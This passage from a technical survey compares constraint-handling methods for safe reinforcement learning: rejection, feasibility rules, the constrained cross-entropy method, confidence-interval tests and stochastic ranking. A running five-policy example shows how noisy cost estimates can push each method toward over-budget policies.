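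Diouane and colleagues give 16v·ln(2/(1 − p))/(ε_f²σ_k⁴) as a sufficient number of evaluations for the accuracy condition, where v is the variance of a single evaluation. Halving the step size σ_k multiplies this number by 16. Their listed settings for control tasks include κ = 0.005 and step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. Even with a step size of 0.1, p = 1/2 and returns with a standard deviation of only 1, the formula gives about 1.4 × 10¹¹ episodes per estimate, and the normal approximation above still gives about 2 × 10¹⁰. Diouane and colleagues note that less accurate estimates can still bring the search to a neighbourhood of the optimum.

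The premise for costs is stricter, because it requires the estimated cost to be within ε_cσ_k of the true expected cost with probability 1 at every iteration. This holds if the policy and the environment are deterministic, because one episode then gives the exact cost. It fails for the uneven version of policy A once ε_cσ_k falls below 20. That version costs 100 in one episode out of five on average and nothing in the rest. With probability 0.8ⁿ, a batch of n episodes contains no costly one, and the estimate is 20 too low. This probability is about 1 in 70,000 for n = 50 and never reaches zero, so no finite batch satisfies the premise.

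### Batches that grow with the search

Larger batches might rescue the premise in a weaker form, though Diouane and colleagues don't prove this. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the error probabilities of all iterations have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many errors occur. The search could allow an error probability of 6δ/(π²k²) at iteration k, which adds up to δ over an endless run. If episode costs range from 0 to H, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient batch size of

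n_k = H²/(2ε_c²σ_k²) · ln(π²k²/(3δ)).

With H = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 5 units of cost, this comes to about 268,000 episodes at iteration 100. A single estimate with the same tolerance and 95% confidence takes 74,000, so protecting against repeated tests increases the number of episodes by a factor of less than four. As σ_k shrinks, n_k grows roughly as 1/σ_k², much more slowly than the 1/σ_k⁴ that the returns require.

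But the search can still fail after finitely many errors. If the algorithm wrongly accepts C, the lower-return B can never replace it, and the search might converge to C even if every later cost estimate were perfect. One solution is to retest the current policy at each iteration and return to an earlier policy if it fails. Another is to rely on the sum of the error probabilities, which implies that no error occurs with confidence 1 − δ. Whatever the theorem establishes for accurate cost estimates would then hold with the same confidence.

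### Experiments from 2022

Diouane and colleagues tested an implementation called PCCES on five tasks. The cost budget was 30 for balancing a pole on a cart, 10 for driving a car up a hill, and 25 for three Safety Gym tasks (PointGoal, PointButton and CarGoal). They compared PCCES with CPO, RCPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, using ten random seeds.

PCCES went slightly over budget early in training, which Diouane and colleagues attribute to noisy estimates, but they report that its final policies were consistently within budget. CPO didn't keep its cost below the limit. Extra runs of CPO on PointButton with different settings and five seeds had average costs between 61 and 83. RCPO and Lagrangian PPO kept costs low but earned less than PCCES on the cart task, PointGoal and PointButton.

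The comparison with CPO may depend on the implementation, since CPO did keep its average cost within budget in Tetteh and Fleming's later tests. The amounts of training are also hard to compare, because PCCES ran for 300 or 500 iterations and the other methods ran for the same number of epochs of 30,000 steps each.

The implementation differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It compares the trial policy's estimated cost with the budget, without the tolerance ε_cσ_k. For the control tasks, it also stops σ_k from falling below 0.001, so the step size can't tend to zero.

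A larger difference is how PCCES chooses its direction. It samples candidates in pairs on opposite sides of the current policy and weights each pair's direction by the difference in return, plus a tiny term for cost. Over-budget candidates count as much as any others, and PCCES uses the budget only to decide whether to accept the trial policy. If return rises most steeply towards higher cost, the direction will tend to point over the boundary. PCCES may then slowly approach the limit and stall there, even if it could raise return by moving along the boundary.

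The published results can't show whether this happens. In additional runs with five seeds, PCCES had average final costs of 7.8, 7.1 and 14.1 on the cart task with budgets of 15, 20 and 35. On the hill task, its average costs were between 2.9 and 3.8 with budgets of 5, 15 and 20, and its return was about 95 each time. Diouane and colleagues conclude that the algorithm isn't very sensitive to the budget. But the average costs were far below most of these budgets, which also suggests that the budget rarely constrained the final policies.

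## Feasibility rules and the constrained cross-entropy method

Rejection leaves over-budget candidates in no particular order, whereas feasibility rules sort them by how far they are over. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, compares candidates in pairs:

- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective value wins.
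- Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

For a policy, the objective is its estimated return, and "feasible" means apparently feasible. No rule weighs return against violation, so the user doesn't have to choose a penalty coefficient. Deb shows how much this choice can matter in the design of a welded beam. Thirteen of 50 runs with a coefficient of 1 found no feasible design in 40,080 evaluations. With larger coefficients, every run found a feasible design, but the best designs were mostly more than 50% worse than the optimum.

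The three rules also fit into a single score:

score = Ĵ if Ĉ ≤ d, and J_min − (Ĉ − d) otherwise,

where J_min is the lowest estimated return among the apparently feasible candidates. If there are none, Deb sets it to zero. With exact costs, B scores 120, A 100, E 60, C 55 and D 25.

Deb points out that a designer need not compute the objective value of an infeasible design. Skipping this step saves nothing when the designs are policies, because the same episodes provide both return and cost.

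### Where the rules differ from rejection

If at least one candidate looks feasible, feasibility rules and the death penalty both select the apparently feasible candidate with the highest return. With noisy costs, they therefore select C equally often.

When too few candidates look feasible to fill the group that a strategy averages, feasibility rules fill the remaining places with the candidates that have the smallest estimated violations, rather than choosing arbitrarily.

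The difference is largest when every candidate is over budget. Suppose the search has found only C and D, and estimates each one's cost from four episodes. Feasibility rules rank C above D 98% of the time. Rejection does so about 65% of the time, because it orders them at random unless C happens to look feasible. A search that uses feasibility rules can therefore start far over budget and still move toward feasible candidates.

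Near the budget, a small error can change the ranking a lot. If the search overestimates B's cost by slightly more than 1 and has the other costs right, B drops from first place to third, behind E, which has half B's return. In *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise the rules for ranking every slightly infeasible solution below every feasible one, however good its objective value. C is no use as a final policy, but it may be a better parent than E for a search trying to reach B.

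The ε-constrained method, which Huang and colleagues attribute to Takahama and Sakai, relaxes this boundary. It treats any violation up to a tolerance ε as zero and ranks those candidates by return. It ranks candidates above the tolerance by violation, smallest first, and uses return to break ties. With ε = 0 the method is the same as Deb's rules, and with ε = ∞ it ranks all candidates by return alone.

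For a single budget, the tolerance has the same effect on ranking as raising d to d + ε. With exact costs, B ranks first if ε is below 5, C if it is between 5 and 35, and D if it is 35 or more. The tolerance therefore has to shrink to zero before the search chooses its final policy. The tolerance in Diouane and colleagues' rejection test shrinks this way, in proportion to the step size.

A tolerance doesn't protect against noise. With four episodes per policy and ε = 5, C passes the test 50% of the time instead of 31%. The safety margin described earlier has the opposite effect because it lowers the budget.

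### The constrained cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method is closely related to the evolution strategy. It draws policies from a probability distribution, selects an elite group and shifts the distribution toward that group. In *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wen and Topcu (2018) combined this method with an ordering much like Deb's, applied to expected episode cost.

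1. Draw n parameter vectors θ from the current distribution.
2. Run each policy and estimate its return and expected cost.
3. Sort the policies by estimated cost and take the cheapest k = ρn as the elites, where ρ is a fraction such as 0.2.
4. If all k are within budget, replace them with the k apparently feasible policies that have the highest returns.
5. Move the distribution towards the elites, giving each a weight proportional to its return.

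For a normal distribution, step 5 moves the centre m to

α·(J₁θ₁ + … + J_kθ_k)/(J₁ + … + J_k) + (1 − α)·m,

where the sums run over the elites and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. (The full algorithm also smooths the old centre with the average of the current sample.) It updates the averages of squares and products of the parameters in the same way, and these determine the variances and covariances.

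The five policies illustrate both cases. With ρ = 0.4, the search needs two elites. The two lowest-cost policies, E and A, are both within budget, so step 4 replaces them with B and A. With ρ = 0.8, the search needs four elites, and the policy with the fourth-lowest cost, C, is over budget. The elites are therefore E, A, B and C, and C gets the largest weight, a third of the total, because it has the highest return.

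The weights must be positive, so Wen and Topcu assume positive returns. They assume nothing about how an episode's return and cost arise from its steps. Setting the cost to 1 for any episode that exceeds a limit, and 0 otherwise, would turn the expected-cost constraint into a chance constraint.

### A surrogate objective and its differential equation

Wen and Topcu describe the search as maximising a surrogate objective. Let v be the parameters of the sampling distribution, and let q be the ρ-quantile of expected cost under it, so that a fraction ρ of the policies cost q or less. The surrogate is

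F(v) = E[J(θ)·I_v(θ)],

where I_v(θ) is 1 for elite policies and 0 for the rest. If q > d, a policy is elite if its expected cost is at most q. If q ≤ d, it is elite if it is feasible and its return is high enough to put it in the top fraction ρ of all policies, counting the return of infeasible ones as zero. The two definitions agree at q = d, because then exactly a fraction ρ of the policies are feasible and all of them are elite. The search can therefore switch from reducing cost to raising return without a jump.

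The convergence proof compares the algorithm with an ordinary differential equation. Let Γ(θ) be the list of statistics that the algorithm averages, which for a normal distribution are the parameters and their products, and let η be the mean of Γ(θ) under the current distribution. The equation is

dη/dt = E[J·I_v·Γ]/E[J·I_v] − η.

The first term is the return-weighted average over the elites. The distribution stops moving when this average equals the average over all policies. Wen and Topcu show that, if the elite group stays fixed during each step, the movement approximately follows the natural gradient of log F, which is a gradient adjusted to the geometry of the distributions.

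Their main theorem states that, with probability 1, η converges to a connected, internally chain recurrent set of this equation. In such a set, the solution can return to its starting point if it gets arbitrarily small pushes along the way. Single equilibria qualify, but so do cycles. The conditions include the following:

- The learning rate falls to zero, but slowly enough that its sum is infinite.
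- The number of policies per generation grows as a power of the generation number.
- The right-hand side of the equation is continuous, and each starting point leads to a unique solution.
- The relevant quantiles are unique.
- Returns and costs are bounded, and returns stay above some positive number.
- The distribution's parameters stay inside a closed, bounded region.

If the right-hand side, as a function of v, is the gradient of some function φ, then an equilibrium at an isolated local maximum of φ is stable, so the search converges to it from nearby. If all equilibria are isolated, the algorithm converges to one of them with probability 1. Wen and Topcu present this second result as a consequence of the proof about φ, so it appears to require φ too. But φ may not exist when the distribution has several parameters, because the elite group changes with v.

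### No theorem says the limit is feasible

These results do not show that an equilibrium is within budget. The conditions also prevent the distribution from collapsing onto a single policy, so the limit is a distribution over policies. Even when q ≤ d, only a fraction ρ of those policies has to be feasible.

Return weights can pull the search away from a feasible policy it has already found. Suppose costs are exact, ρ = 0.2, α = 1, and the 100 candidates are 10 copies of B and 90 of D. Fewer than 20 candidates are feasible, so the elites are the ten copies of B and ten of D. B gets 40% of the weight. The next generation then has enough feasible policies for the method to switch to ranking them by return, and B takes over the population.

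However, Wen and Topcu replace J with exp(J) when an objective can be zero or negative. Here, that would make each copy of D outweigh each copy of B by a factor of e⁶⁰. The next generation would consist almost entirely of D, and the search would stay there, 35 units over budget. The example shows that choosing elites by cost isn't enough if return then determines their weights. Weights based on rank, as in Hansen's scheme, would avoid the problem. The example isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because it doesn't meet the theorem's continuity conditions.

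### How errors in estimated cost change the limit

According to Wen and Topcu's outline of the proof, the estimated returns, costs and quantiles converge to their true values. Their conditions require the number of policies per generation to grow, but don't restrict the number of episodes per policy. Adding policies makes the quantiles more accurate without improving any single policy's cost estimate, and each generation draws new policies with new errors. The outline therefore seems to need either exact evaluations or a growing number of episodes per policy.

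Otherwise, the search can converge to a policy that is over budget, as a calculation with the five policies shows. Suppose the population is very large and starts with equal shares of all five, each policy's cost is estimated from four episodes with a standard error of 10, ρ = 0.2 and α = 1. About half the candidates look feasible, so the search ranks those by return. C is 5 units over budget and passes the cost test only 31% of the time, but the copies that pass rank above every copy of B. C's share of the population rises from 20% to 35%, 58%, 91% and then 100%, and a larger population wouldn't change this.

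With ρ = 0.4, the same calculation ends at B, because too few copies of C pass to fill the elite group. As a rough rule, the search converges to the policy with the highest return among those that pass the cost test with probability at least ρ. If errors are normal, such a policy can be over budget by up to

z·s/√n,

where n is now the number of episodes per policy and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ. In the example this is 8.4 units for ρ = 0.2 and 12.8 for ρ = 0.1, so a more selective search tolerates a larger excess. Bringing it below 1 unit at ρ = 0.2 takes about 283 episodes per policy.

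### Tests on robot navigation

Wen and Topcu tested the method on a simulated robot that senses only its surroundings and has to reach a goal region while avoiding a bad one. Its movements are deterministic and each episode has 30 steps. The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 30 units.

The experiments used four combinations of objective and constraint. The objectives reward either time spent in certain areas or distance from the bad region. The constraints use negative costs to express what the robot must achieve. Two require it to reach the goal in at least half its episodes, and a third requires it to spend an average of at least five steps there. The fourth requires it to reach the goal without ever entering the bad region in at least half its episodes. Some of these quantities depend on the whole path, so they aren't sums of costs that depend only on the current state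 and action.

The baselines were CPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a gradient method without constraints. Wen and Topcu ran each experiment five times. The constrained cross-entropy method started from random infeasible policies and ended with feasible results in all four experiments. CPO either needed far more episodes to find a feasible policy or converged to an infeasible one, especially when the constraint depended on the whole path.

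The first experiment also included runs that started from feasible policies. CPO soon exceeded the limit and then behaved much as it had from an infeasible start. The cross-entropy method also exceeded it early on, but recovered much faster than it had from an infeasible start. The cross-entropy method therefore doesn't provide safe learning, even when it starts within budget.

The experiments on the fourth constraint also included TRPO with a fixed linear penalty, using a coefficient of 100. The resulting policies either broke the constraint or satisfied it by a wide margin. The cross-entropy method achieved a higher objective value than any feasible policy from TRPO or CPO.

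The results for the cross-entropy method are averages over its final distribution, while those for CPO and TRPO are for single policies. An average within the limit shows only that the distribution is feasible as a mixture policy.

Wen and Topcu (2021) added a second example in the journal version, a constrained linear-quadratic regulator, which is a control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They report that the method reached the global optimum with high probability. Wen (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications*, takes a problem with two state variables and one input and plots 50 learned policies for each of several network structures against the known global optimum.

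These are small problems, and scale was one of the main concerns in the published reviews of *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One reviewer said the use of a single task was perhaps the paper's largest weakness, and another asked for a discussion of scalability. A third asked for a comparison on the MuJoCo robot tasks used to test CPO, and seemed to doubt that the method could satisfy the constraint at every update. This reviewer also wrote that the method converges to a feasible local maximum, which is a stronger result than the paper's theorems.

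The third reviewer also asked why the authors hadn't used the ordinary cross-entropy method with a slowly changing Lagrange multiplier. In the running example with exact costs, the constrained method can settle on B, whereas a Lagrangian version would alternate between C and E.

Wen and Topcu expect their method to need more samples than gradient methods, particularly for large policies, because it can't infer how an untried policy would perform. They note that it is easy to run in parallel and suggest using it to train the low-level parts of a policy while a higher level sets intermediate goals. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) searches over sequences of control actions rather than policies, and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions with an ensemble of neural networks.

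### Confidence intervals in place of a pass mark

CR-EA-C, an algorithm Halim and colleagues published in September 2026, addresses the weakness shown by the cross-entropy calculation because it requires strong evidence before classifying a candidate as feasible. For a policy with a single budget, its chance constraint is P[C(τ) ≤ d] ≥ 1 − α, which means that an episode's safety cost C(τ) must stay within the budget d with probability at least 1 − α.

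If the five policies' episode costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, E stays within the budget of 25 in 84% of episodes, A in 60% and B in 52%. None of the five would meet a requirement to stay within the budget in 90% of episodes.

The algorithm counts how many of a candidate's samples satisfy the constraints and computes a 99% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true probability of satisfying them. This interval uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. If x of n samples satisfy the constraints, the lower end is the probability at which x or more successes would occur only 0.5% of the time, and the upper end is the probability at which x or fewer would. The candidate is "feasible" if the lower end is at least 1 − α, "infeasible" if the upper end is below 1 − α, and "maybe feasible" otherwise.

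For a 90% requirement, three failures in the first three samples are enough for the "infeasible" label. A single failure raises the number of samples needed for the "feasible" label from 51 to 72. Candidates near the limit need many more samples. With an 80% requirement, E would be feasible but would need more than 500 episodes for an even chance of getting the "feasible" label.

The algorithm then compares every pair of candidates by Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its estimated standard error and allows for unequal variances. Each comparison counts as a win, a tie or a loss at the 95% confidence level. Among 100 identical candidates, about 250 of the 4,950 pairs would appear to differ by chance. However, the ranking uses each candidate's total number of wins, so one false result has little effect.

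Feasible candidates rank above maybe feasible ones, which rank above infeasible ones. The order within the feasible group depends on wins on the objective, and the order within the infeasible group depends first on wins on average violation. In the maybe feasible group, candidates with the highest lower confidence bound come first until a fifth of the population is confirmed feasible. After that, the objective takes priority.

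New candidates start with three samples. The algorithm gives further samples first to any maybe feasible candidate, then to those that appear better than the current leader, and then to feasible or maybe feasible candidates that tie with it. If more than a fifth of the population is still in contention at the end of a generation, the algorithm doubles the sampling budget for the next one.

At the end of each generation, the algorithm overrides its ranking by moving the best maybe feasible candidates, up to a fifth of the population size, ahead of all the confirmed feasible ones, so they survive into the next generation. Some turn out to be infeasible, but keeping them lets the search approach the feasibility boundary from both sides. This override also protects good candidates such as B, which are hard to distinguish from over-budget policies with only a few samples.

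Halim and colleagues tested this step by replacing it with ordinary feasibility-first survival and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The original did clearly better in the median run on all three benchmark problems. This test is more direct evidence about constraint handling under noise than their comparison with other algorithms.

### Results and failed runs

In the main comparison, each algorithm had 150,000 evaluations per run. CR-EA-C had 31 runs per problem, and Halim and colleagues checked each final solution with 300,000 new samples. The table shows average objective values for CR-EA-C and the two rivals that came closest to satisfying the constraints consistently.

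| Problem | Required probability | CR-EA-C | ASIA | IOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage network (lower is better) | 90% | 116.8 | 118.5 | 147.6 |
| Oil production (lower is better) | 80% | 138.5 | 147.6 | 153.0 |
| Test function (higher is better) | 70% | 11.8 | 8.6 | 8.5 |

On the storage problem, four of the 31 runs of CR-EA-C ended with an infeasible solution. These solutions narrowly missed the requirement, satisfying the constraints with probabilities between 89.6% and 89.9%. The averages for CR-EA-C exclude failed runs. Each check has a low error rate, but such failures can still occur because a search makes many checks.

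The figures for the rival algorithms come from an earlier paper, and Halim and colleagues couldn't tell whether those averages also left out failed runs. On the oil production problem, SSGA-II fell about 9.5 percentage points short of the required probability on average, but its average cost of 142.6 was still higher than CR-EA-C's. A looser constraint should allow a lower cost, so SSGA-II either searched poorly or solved a slightly different version of the problem.

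Halim and colleagues also compared CR-EA-C with simpler evolutionary algorithms that took a fixed 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 samples per candidate. On a transport problem with a 95% requirement and 2.5 million evaluations, all 31 runs of CR-EA-C were feasible, while the simpler versions had between 4 and 13 failed runs. But the successful runs with 250 samples had a better objective value, with an average cost of about 57,300 compared with 63,500 for CR-EA-C.

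A pension fund problem gave the opposite result. With 100,000 evaluations, CR-EA-C had one failed run, while the versions with 250 and 500 samples had none. CR-EA-C's average return was about 93,000, compared with 85,100 for the 250-sample version, and its best run came close to the known optimum of 98,160.

In each of the five problems, the algorithm chooses a fixed list of numbers, such as how much to ship from each supplier to each customer, and random quantities then determine whether the constraints hold. None of them is therefore a sequential decision task. The pension fund has to meet payments over 15 years, but it buys all its bonds at the start and can't react to later events.

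## Stochastic ranking

Feasibility rules place every candidate that looks feasible above every one that doesn't, even when an over-budget policy such as C would make a better parent. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, proposed letting return decide some of these comparisons at random. Their method sorts the candidates as follows:

1. Put the candidates in random order.
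2. Go through the list from front to back and compare each candidate with the one behind it.
3. If both look feasible, the one with the higher return goes in front.
4. If at least one looks infeasible, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below P_f, the higher return goes in front. Otherwise the smaller violation does.
5. Repeat the sweep, typically as many times as there are candidates, and stop early if a whole sweep changes nothing.

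Without the random draw, this is a bubble sort, a simple method that orders a list by swapping neighbours. The user sets only P_f. With P_f = 0 the sort produces the same order as feasibility rules, and with P_f = 1 it ignores cost. (Runarsson and Yao square the violation, but with a single budget this doesn't affect the order.)

### Too little penalty and too much

Runarsson and Yao wanted to avoid choosing a penalty coefficient. With exact costs, a hinge penalty coefficient below 4/3 leaves the five policies of the running example in order of return, with D first, which they call under-penalisation. Above 16, every feasible policy outranks every infeasible one, which they call over-penalisation. Return and cost both influence the order only between these two thresholds. The thresholds change with each new population, so the same coefficient can be too low in one generation and too high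 in another.

Too little penalty can leave the search over budget, and too much can trap it in one feasible region. P_f sets this balance directly, as the share of comparisons involving an over-budget candidate that are made on return. It also doesn't depend on units, so multiplying every return by ten changes nothing. *Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, a later book chapter by the same two authors, makes the more general point that applying different penalty functions amounts to using different selection schemes.

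P_f should be below one half because the search is meant to end with a feasible solution. When a candidate has a higher return but a larger violation than its neighbour, it wins each comparison with probability P_f. If P_f is below one half, the candidate loses more often than it wins, so it tends to drift towards the back of the list. Runarsson and Yao argue that with enough sweeps, the order will match the one given by feasibility rules.

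This drift can be slow, and it occurs only in a long list. If B and C are the only candidates, the latest comparison decides their order, so at P_f = 0.45 C ranks first about 45% of the time, however many sweeps the sort makes. In a population of 50 copies of B and 50 of C, with exact costs, each sweep moves an average of only 0.05 copies of B from the back half to the front half. After 100 sweeps, about 20 of the first 50 candidates are copies of C, compared with 25 in a random order and none under feasibility rules.

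Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 mathematical functions with exact constraints. Their evolution strategy drew 200 candidates per generation and kept the best 30. With P_f = 0.45, all 30 runs found the known optimum on six of the functions. With P_f = 0, results were worse on six functions and about the same on the others. With P_f = 0.475, results improved on most functions, but on one of them only six of 30 runs found any feasible solution. The same strategy with Joines and Houck's dynamic penalty did worse on ten of the 13.

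In later tests by Ameca-Alducin and colleagues, stochastic ranking was fast but reached the optimum less reliably. Huang and colleagues object that each comparison uses either the objective or the violation, never both. In the running example, C and D therefore have the same 45% chance of beating B, although D is seven times as far over budget as C.

### Comparing B with C

With true costs, B is feasible and C is 5 units over budget, so the sort draws a random number to choose how to compare them. At P_f = 0.45, it compares them by return 45% of the time, and C wins, 140 to 120. The other 55% of the time, it compares them by violation, and B wins.

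With costs estimated from four episodes per policy, C can win in three ways:

- Both policies look feasible, with probability 0.17, and C wins on return.
- At least one looks infeasible, with probability 0.83, and the draw selects return. This adds 0.45 × 0.83 = 0.38.
- At least one looks infeasible, the draw selects violation, and C has the smaller estimated violation. This adds 0.55 × 0.27 = 0.15.

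The total is 0.69, so C wins more than two-thirds of comparisons even though P_f is below one half. The table compares this probability with the one under feasibility rules and adds two other pairs of policies. Each figure is the chance that the policy with the higher return wins a single comparison.

| Comparison | Feasibility rules, true costs | Feasibility rules, four episodes | P_f = 0.45, true costs | P_f = 0.45, four episodes |
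|---|---|---|---|---|
| C against B | 0% | 43% | 45% | 69% |
| D against B | 0% | 0.5% | 45% | 45% |
| B against E | 100% | 54% | 100% | 75% |

The deliberate randomness and the error in the costs both raise C's chance of beating B. The errors alone give C a 43% chance, and the randomness adds another 25 percentage points. To bring C's chance back down to 45%, the user would have to set P_f to about 0.03.

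The random draw corrects some of the errors that feasibility rules make when ranking B against E. Both policies are feasible, so B should always rank higher, but its estimated cost is over budget 46% of the time. Feasibility rules then usually rank it below E, whereas with the draw, 45% of those cases are ranked by return.

The random draw compensates for cost errors only when they make a good policy look infeasible. It favours return in every doubtful comparison, whether the cost estimate is too high or too low, so it can't correct for noise.

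The two kinds of randomness also need different remedies. Each sweep makes new random draws but uses the same cost estimates. In the population of 50 copies each of B and C, about 15 copies of C would look feasible by luck. These copies never lose a comparison to a copy of B, so extra sweeps only help move them to the front of the ranking. More episodes reduce the cost errors but don't change the random draws. With 100 episodes per policy, C still wins 46% of its comparisons with B.

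### Evolutionary constrained reinforcement learning in 2023

Hu and colleagues brought stochastic ranking to robot control in 2023 with evolutionary constrained reinforcement learning (ECRL). The algorithm evolves a population of policy networks, called actors, while training a separate network, the learner, by soft actor-critic. This gradient method uses a second set of networks to predict future reward and encourages varied actions.

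In one generation, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Each actor runs one episode. The algorithm stores every step of it together with the actor's own multiplier λ, and puts the episode's cost in a constraint buffer that holds 100 past values.
2. Stochastic ranking sorts the actors by return and violation.
3. The best actors survive unchanged, while crossover and mutation alter the rest.
4. The learner runs an episode of its own and then trains on a random batch of stored steps, with reward r − λc. The λ in this formula is the one stored with each step.
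5. The learner's multiplier rises or falls by the usual Lagrangian update.
6. A copy of the learner replaces the lowest-ranked actor. The multiplier in that position moves according to the average excess of 32 costs from the constraint buffer.

The ranking does not use the multipliers. They affect only what the learner learns, which reaches the population through copies of the learner.

Stochastic ranking was meant to resolve the conflict between the learner and selection. This conflict appeared in the sweep of fixed penalties, when most of the learner's training data came from actors that ignored the constraint.

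The five tasks and the torque limit of 0.4 were the same as in that sweep. The limit applies to the average per step, so a longer episode doesn't use up more of it. For episodes of exactly 1,000 steps, it is equivalent to a total budget of 400. Hu and colleagues trained every algorithm for a million steps and compared ECRL with five others:

- RCPO
- interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), which adds a barrier that grows near the limit
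- evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL) without constraints
- ERL with an RCPO learner
- ERL with a fixed penalty of 0.001

On Ant, every method met the limit, and ECRL's reward was similar to that of three other methods. On Hopper and Swimmer, only ECRL met the limit. No method met it on HalfCheetah or Walker2d, although ECRL had the smallest violation. This was a good result in 2023 against the methods chosen, but ECRL still exceeded the limit on two of the five tasks.

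### What the 2023 ablation isolates

Hu and colleagues also removed parts of ECRL to see what each contributed. One variant kept stochastic ranking but dropped the multipliers and the constraint buffer. Another combined stochastic ranking with a fixed penalty of 0.001. A third kept the multipliers and the buffer but ranked actors by reward alone.

The full algorithm had the lowest violation on four of the five tasks and was the only version within the limit on Hopper and Swimmer. On Walker2d it also had the highest reward, at nearly 5,000. Using only stochastic ranking or only the multipliers and buffer was better than unconstrained ERL, but neither worked well except on Ant.

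The third variant gives the clearest evidence for stochastic ranking because it changes only how evolution selects actors. The case for the constraint buffer is weaker. The multipliers' step size is 0.00001, and the torque can exceed its limit by at most 0.6. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so a million steps allow fewer than 1,000 generations. If each multiplier is updated at most once per generation, as in the published pseudocode, it changes by less than 0.006 during the run. The actors' multipliers start at random values between 0 and 1, so their average stays near 0.5.

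The fixed penalty in the second variant was 500 times smaller than that. ECRL's advantage over it may therefore come from a larger penalty rather than the buffer or any adaptation. The algorithm's settings also omit P_f, so readers can't tell how strongly the ranking favoured low cost.

Each actor's cost comes from a single episode. That may be enough for average torque, because an episode averages over many steps and the robot moves in much the same way each time. A single episode would be less suitable for costs from occasional collisions. In the running example, where episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, using one episode per policy raises C's chance of beating B to 74%. Surviving actors run again in the next generation, so a lucky estimate doesn't last, but the actor may already have become a parent by then.

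### The 2025 version for vehicle dispatching

In 2025, Hu and colleagues adapted the idea to material handling, the vehicle-dispatching problem mentioned earlier. New tasks arrive without warning and vehicles can break down. The policy must minimise the makespan, the time until the last vehicle finishes, while keeping the average delay per task below 50. It receives both numbers only when all tasks are done.

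This version, adaptive constrained evolutionary reinforcement learning (ACERL), is a plain evolution strategy with no gradient-based learner and no multipliers. It draws 256 actors around the current centre in each of 128 generations. Each actor runs one episode on one of eight training instances, which are recorded lists of tasks. The algorithm chooses instances adaptively, favouring those it has rarely tried or on which the policy does poorly.

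Makespans from different instances aren't comparable, so stochastic ranking sorts each actor only against others on the same instance. With an even split, that would be 32 actors per group. Each actor's rank becomes its fitness f, and the centre θ moves by

θ ← θ + α/(Nσ) · (f₁ε₁ + … + f_Nε_N),

where εᵢ is the random perturbation that produced actor i, σ is the size of the perturbations and α is a learning rate. ACERL then discards all 256 actors.

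The resulting policies met the delay limit in 100% of tests on the training instances and 97% on eight new ones. The next best method, a simple rule that serves the most urgent task first, met it in 86% and 73% of tests, and a version of RCPO met it in 60% and 63%. The policies' average delay was at most 36.1 on every new instance, well within the limit, although a few individual tests exceeded it.

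When Hu and colleagues added more noise to the task arrival times, the share of ACERL's tests within the limit varied between 75% and 95%. At the noise level where ACERL's share was 75%, a simple rule that always sends the nearest vehicle reached 77%, though with slightly worse makespan and delay. When they left one instance out of training, the policy's average delay on that instance was 54.0, over the limit of 50, whereas serving the most urgent task first gave 33.9.

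The ablation compared four ways of scoring actors and three ways of choosing training instances. The table shows the share of tests on new instances that met the limit.

| Scoring of actors | Adaptive choice | Uniform | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic ranking | 97% | 92% | 93% |
| Weighted sum of reward and penalty | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Rank by reward alone | 93% | 91% | 82% |
| Raw reward | 82% | 80% | 82% |

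Stochastic ranking clearly outperformed the weighted sum only when ACERL also chose its instances adaptively. When ACERL chose them uniformly, the two performed about equally well. This is some evidence of how stochastic ranking compares with a penalty within the same evolution strategy, but the comparison doesn't isolate constraint handling, because the weighted sum used raw values while stochastic ranking used ranks.

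Ranking by reward alone also satisfied the constraint in 93% of tests with adaptive choice. Shorter makespans evidently tend to come with shorter delays, so return and cost conflict much less here than in the five-policy example. The task is therefore a fairly easy test of a constraint-handling technique.

### A bound on gradient bias

The 2025 paper includes a theorem about stochastic ranking, for a single instance with exact values. Sorting isn't a smooth operation, so the theorem replaces it with a smooth objective:

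f_SR(θ) = P_f·J(θ) − (1 − P_f)·φ′(θ), with φ′(θ) = ρ·ln(1 + exp[(J_C(θ) − d)/ρ]).

The function φ′ is a smoothed version of the hinge violation and approaches it as ρ goes to zero. By the theorem, if σ is small enough, the evolution strategy's average gradient estimate differs from the true gradient of f_SR by at most a chosen amount ℰ.

The proof uses pairs of perturbations, θ + σε and θ − σε. The second-order terms of the Taylor expansion cancel in the difference between their scores. If τ bounds the third derivative, the remaining error is at most τσ²‖ε‖³. Multiplying by ε and averaging gives a bias of at most 3τσ²n² for a network with n weights.

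The sufficient condition on σ is very strict:

σ < (1/35)·√(ℰ/(τn³L)),

where L is at least 1 and depends on how steeply return and cost can change. ACERL's network has two hidden layers of 128 units and so more than 16,000 weights. With ℰ = τ = 1, σ would have to be below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. The final step of the proof needs only a σ below about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still small. Making ρ smaller, so that φ′ resembles the true violation more closely, increases τ in proportion to 1/ρ² and tightens the condition further.

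Even with no bias at all, the theorem would say nothing about whether the policy meets its budget. Dividing f_SR by P_f shows that it is a penalty function with coefficient (1 − P_f)/P_f. At P_f = 0.45 this is about 1.22, and as ρ approaches zero the five policies have these scores:

- D: 180 − 1.22 × 35 = 137.2
- C: 140 − 1.22 × 5 = 133.9
- B: 120

Exact gradient ascent on this objective would favour D, which is 35 units over budget. B would score highest only if P_f were below 0.2.

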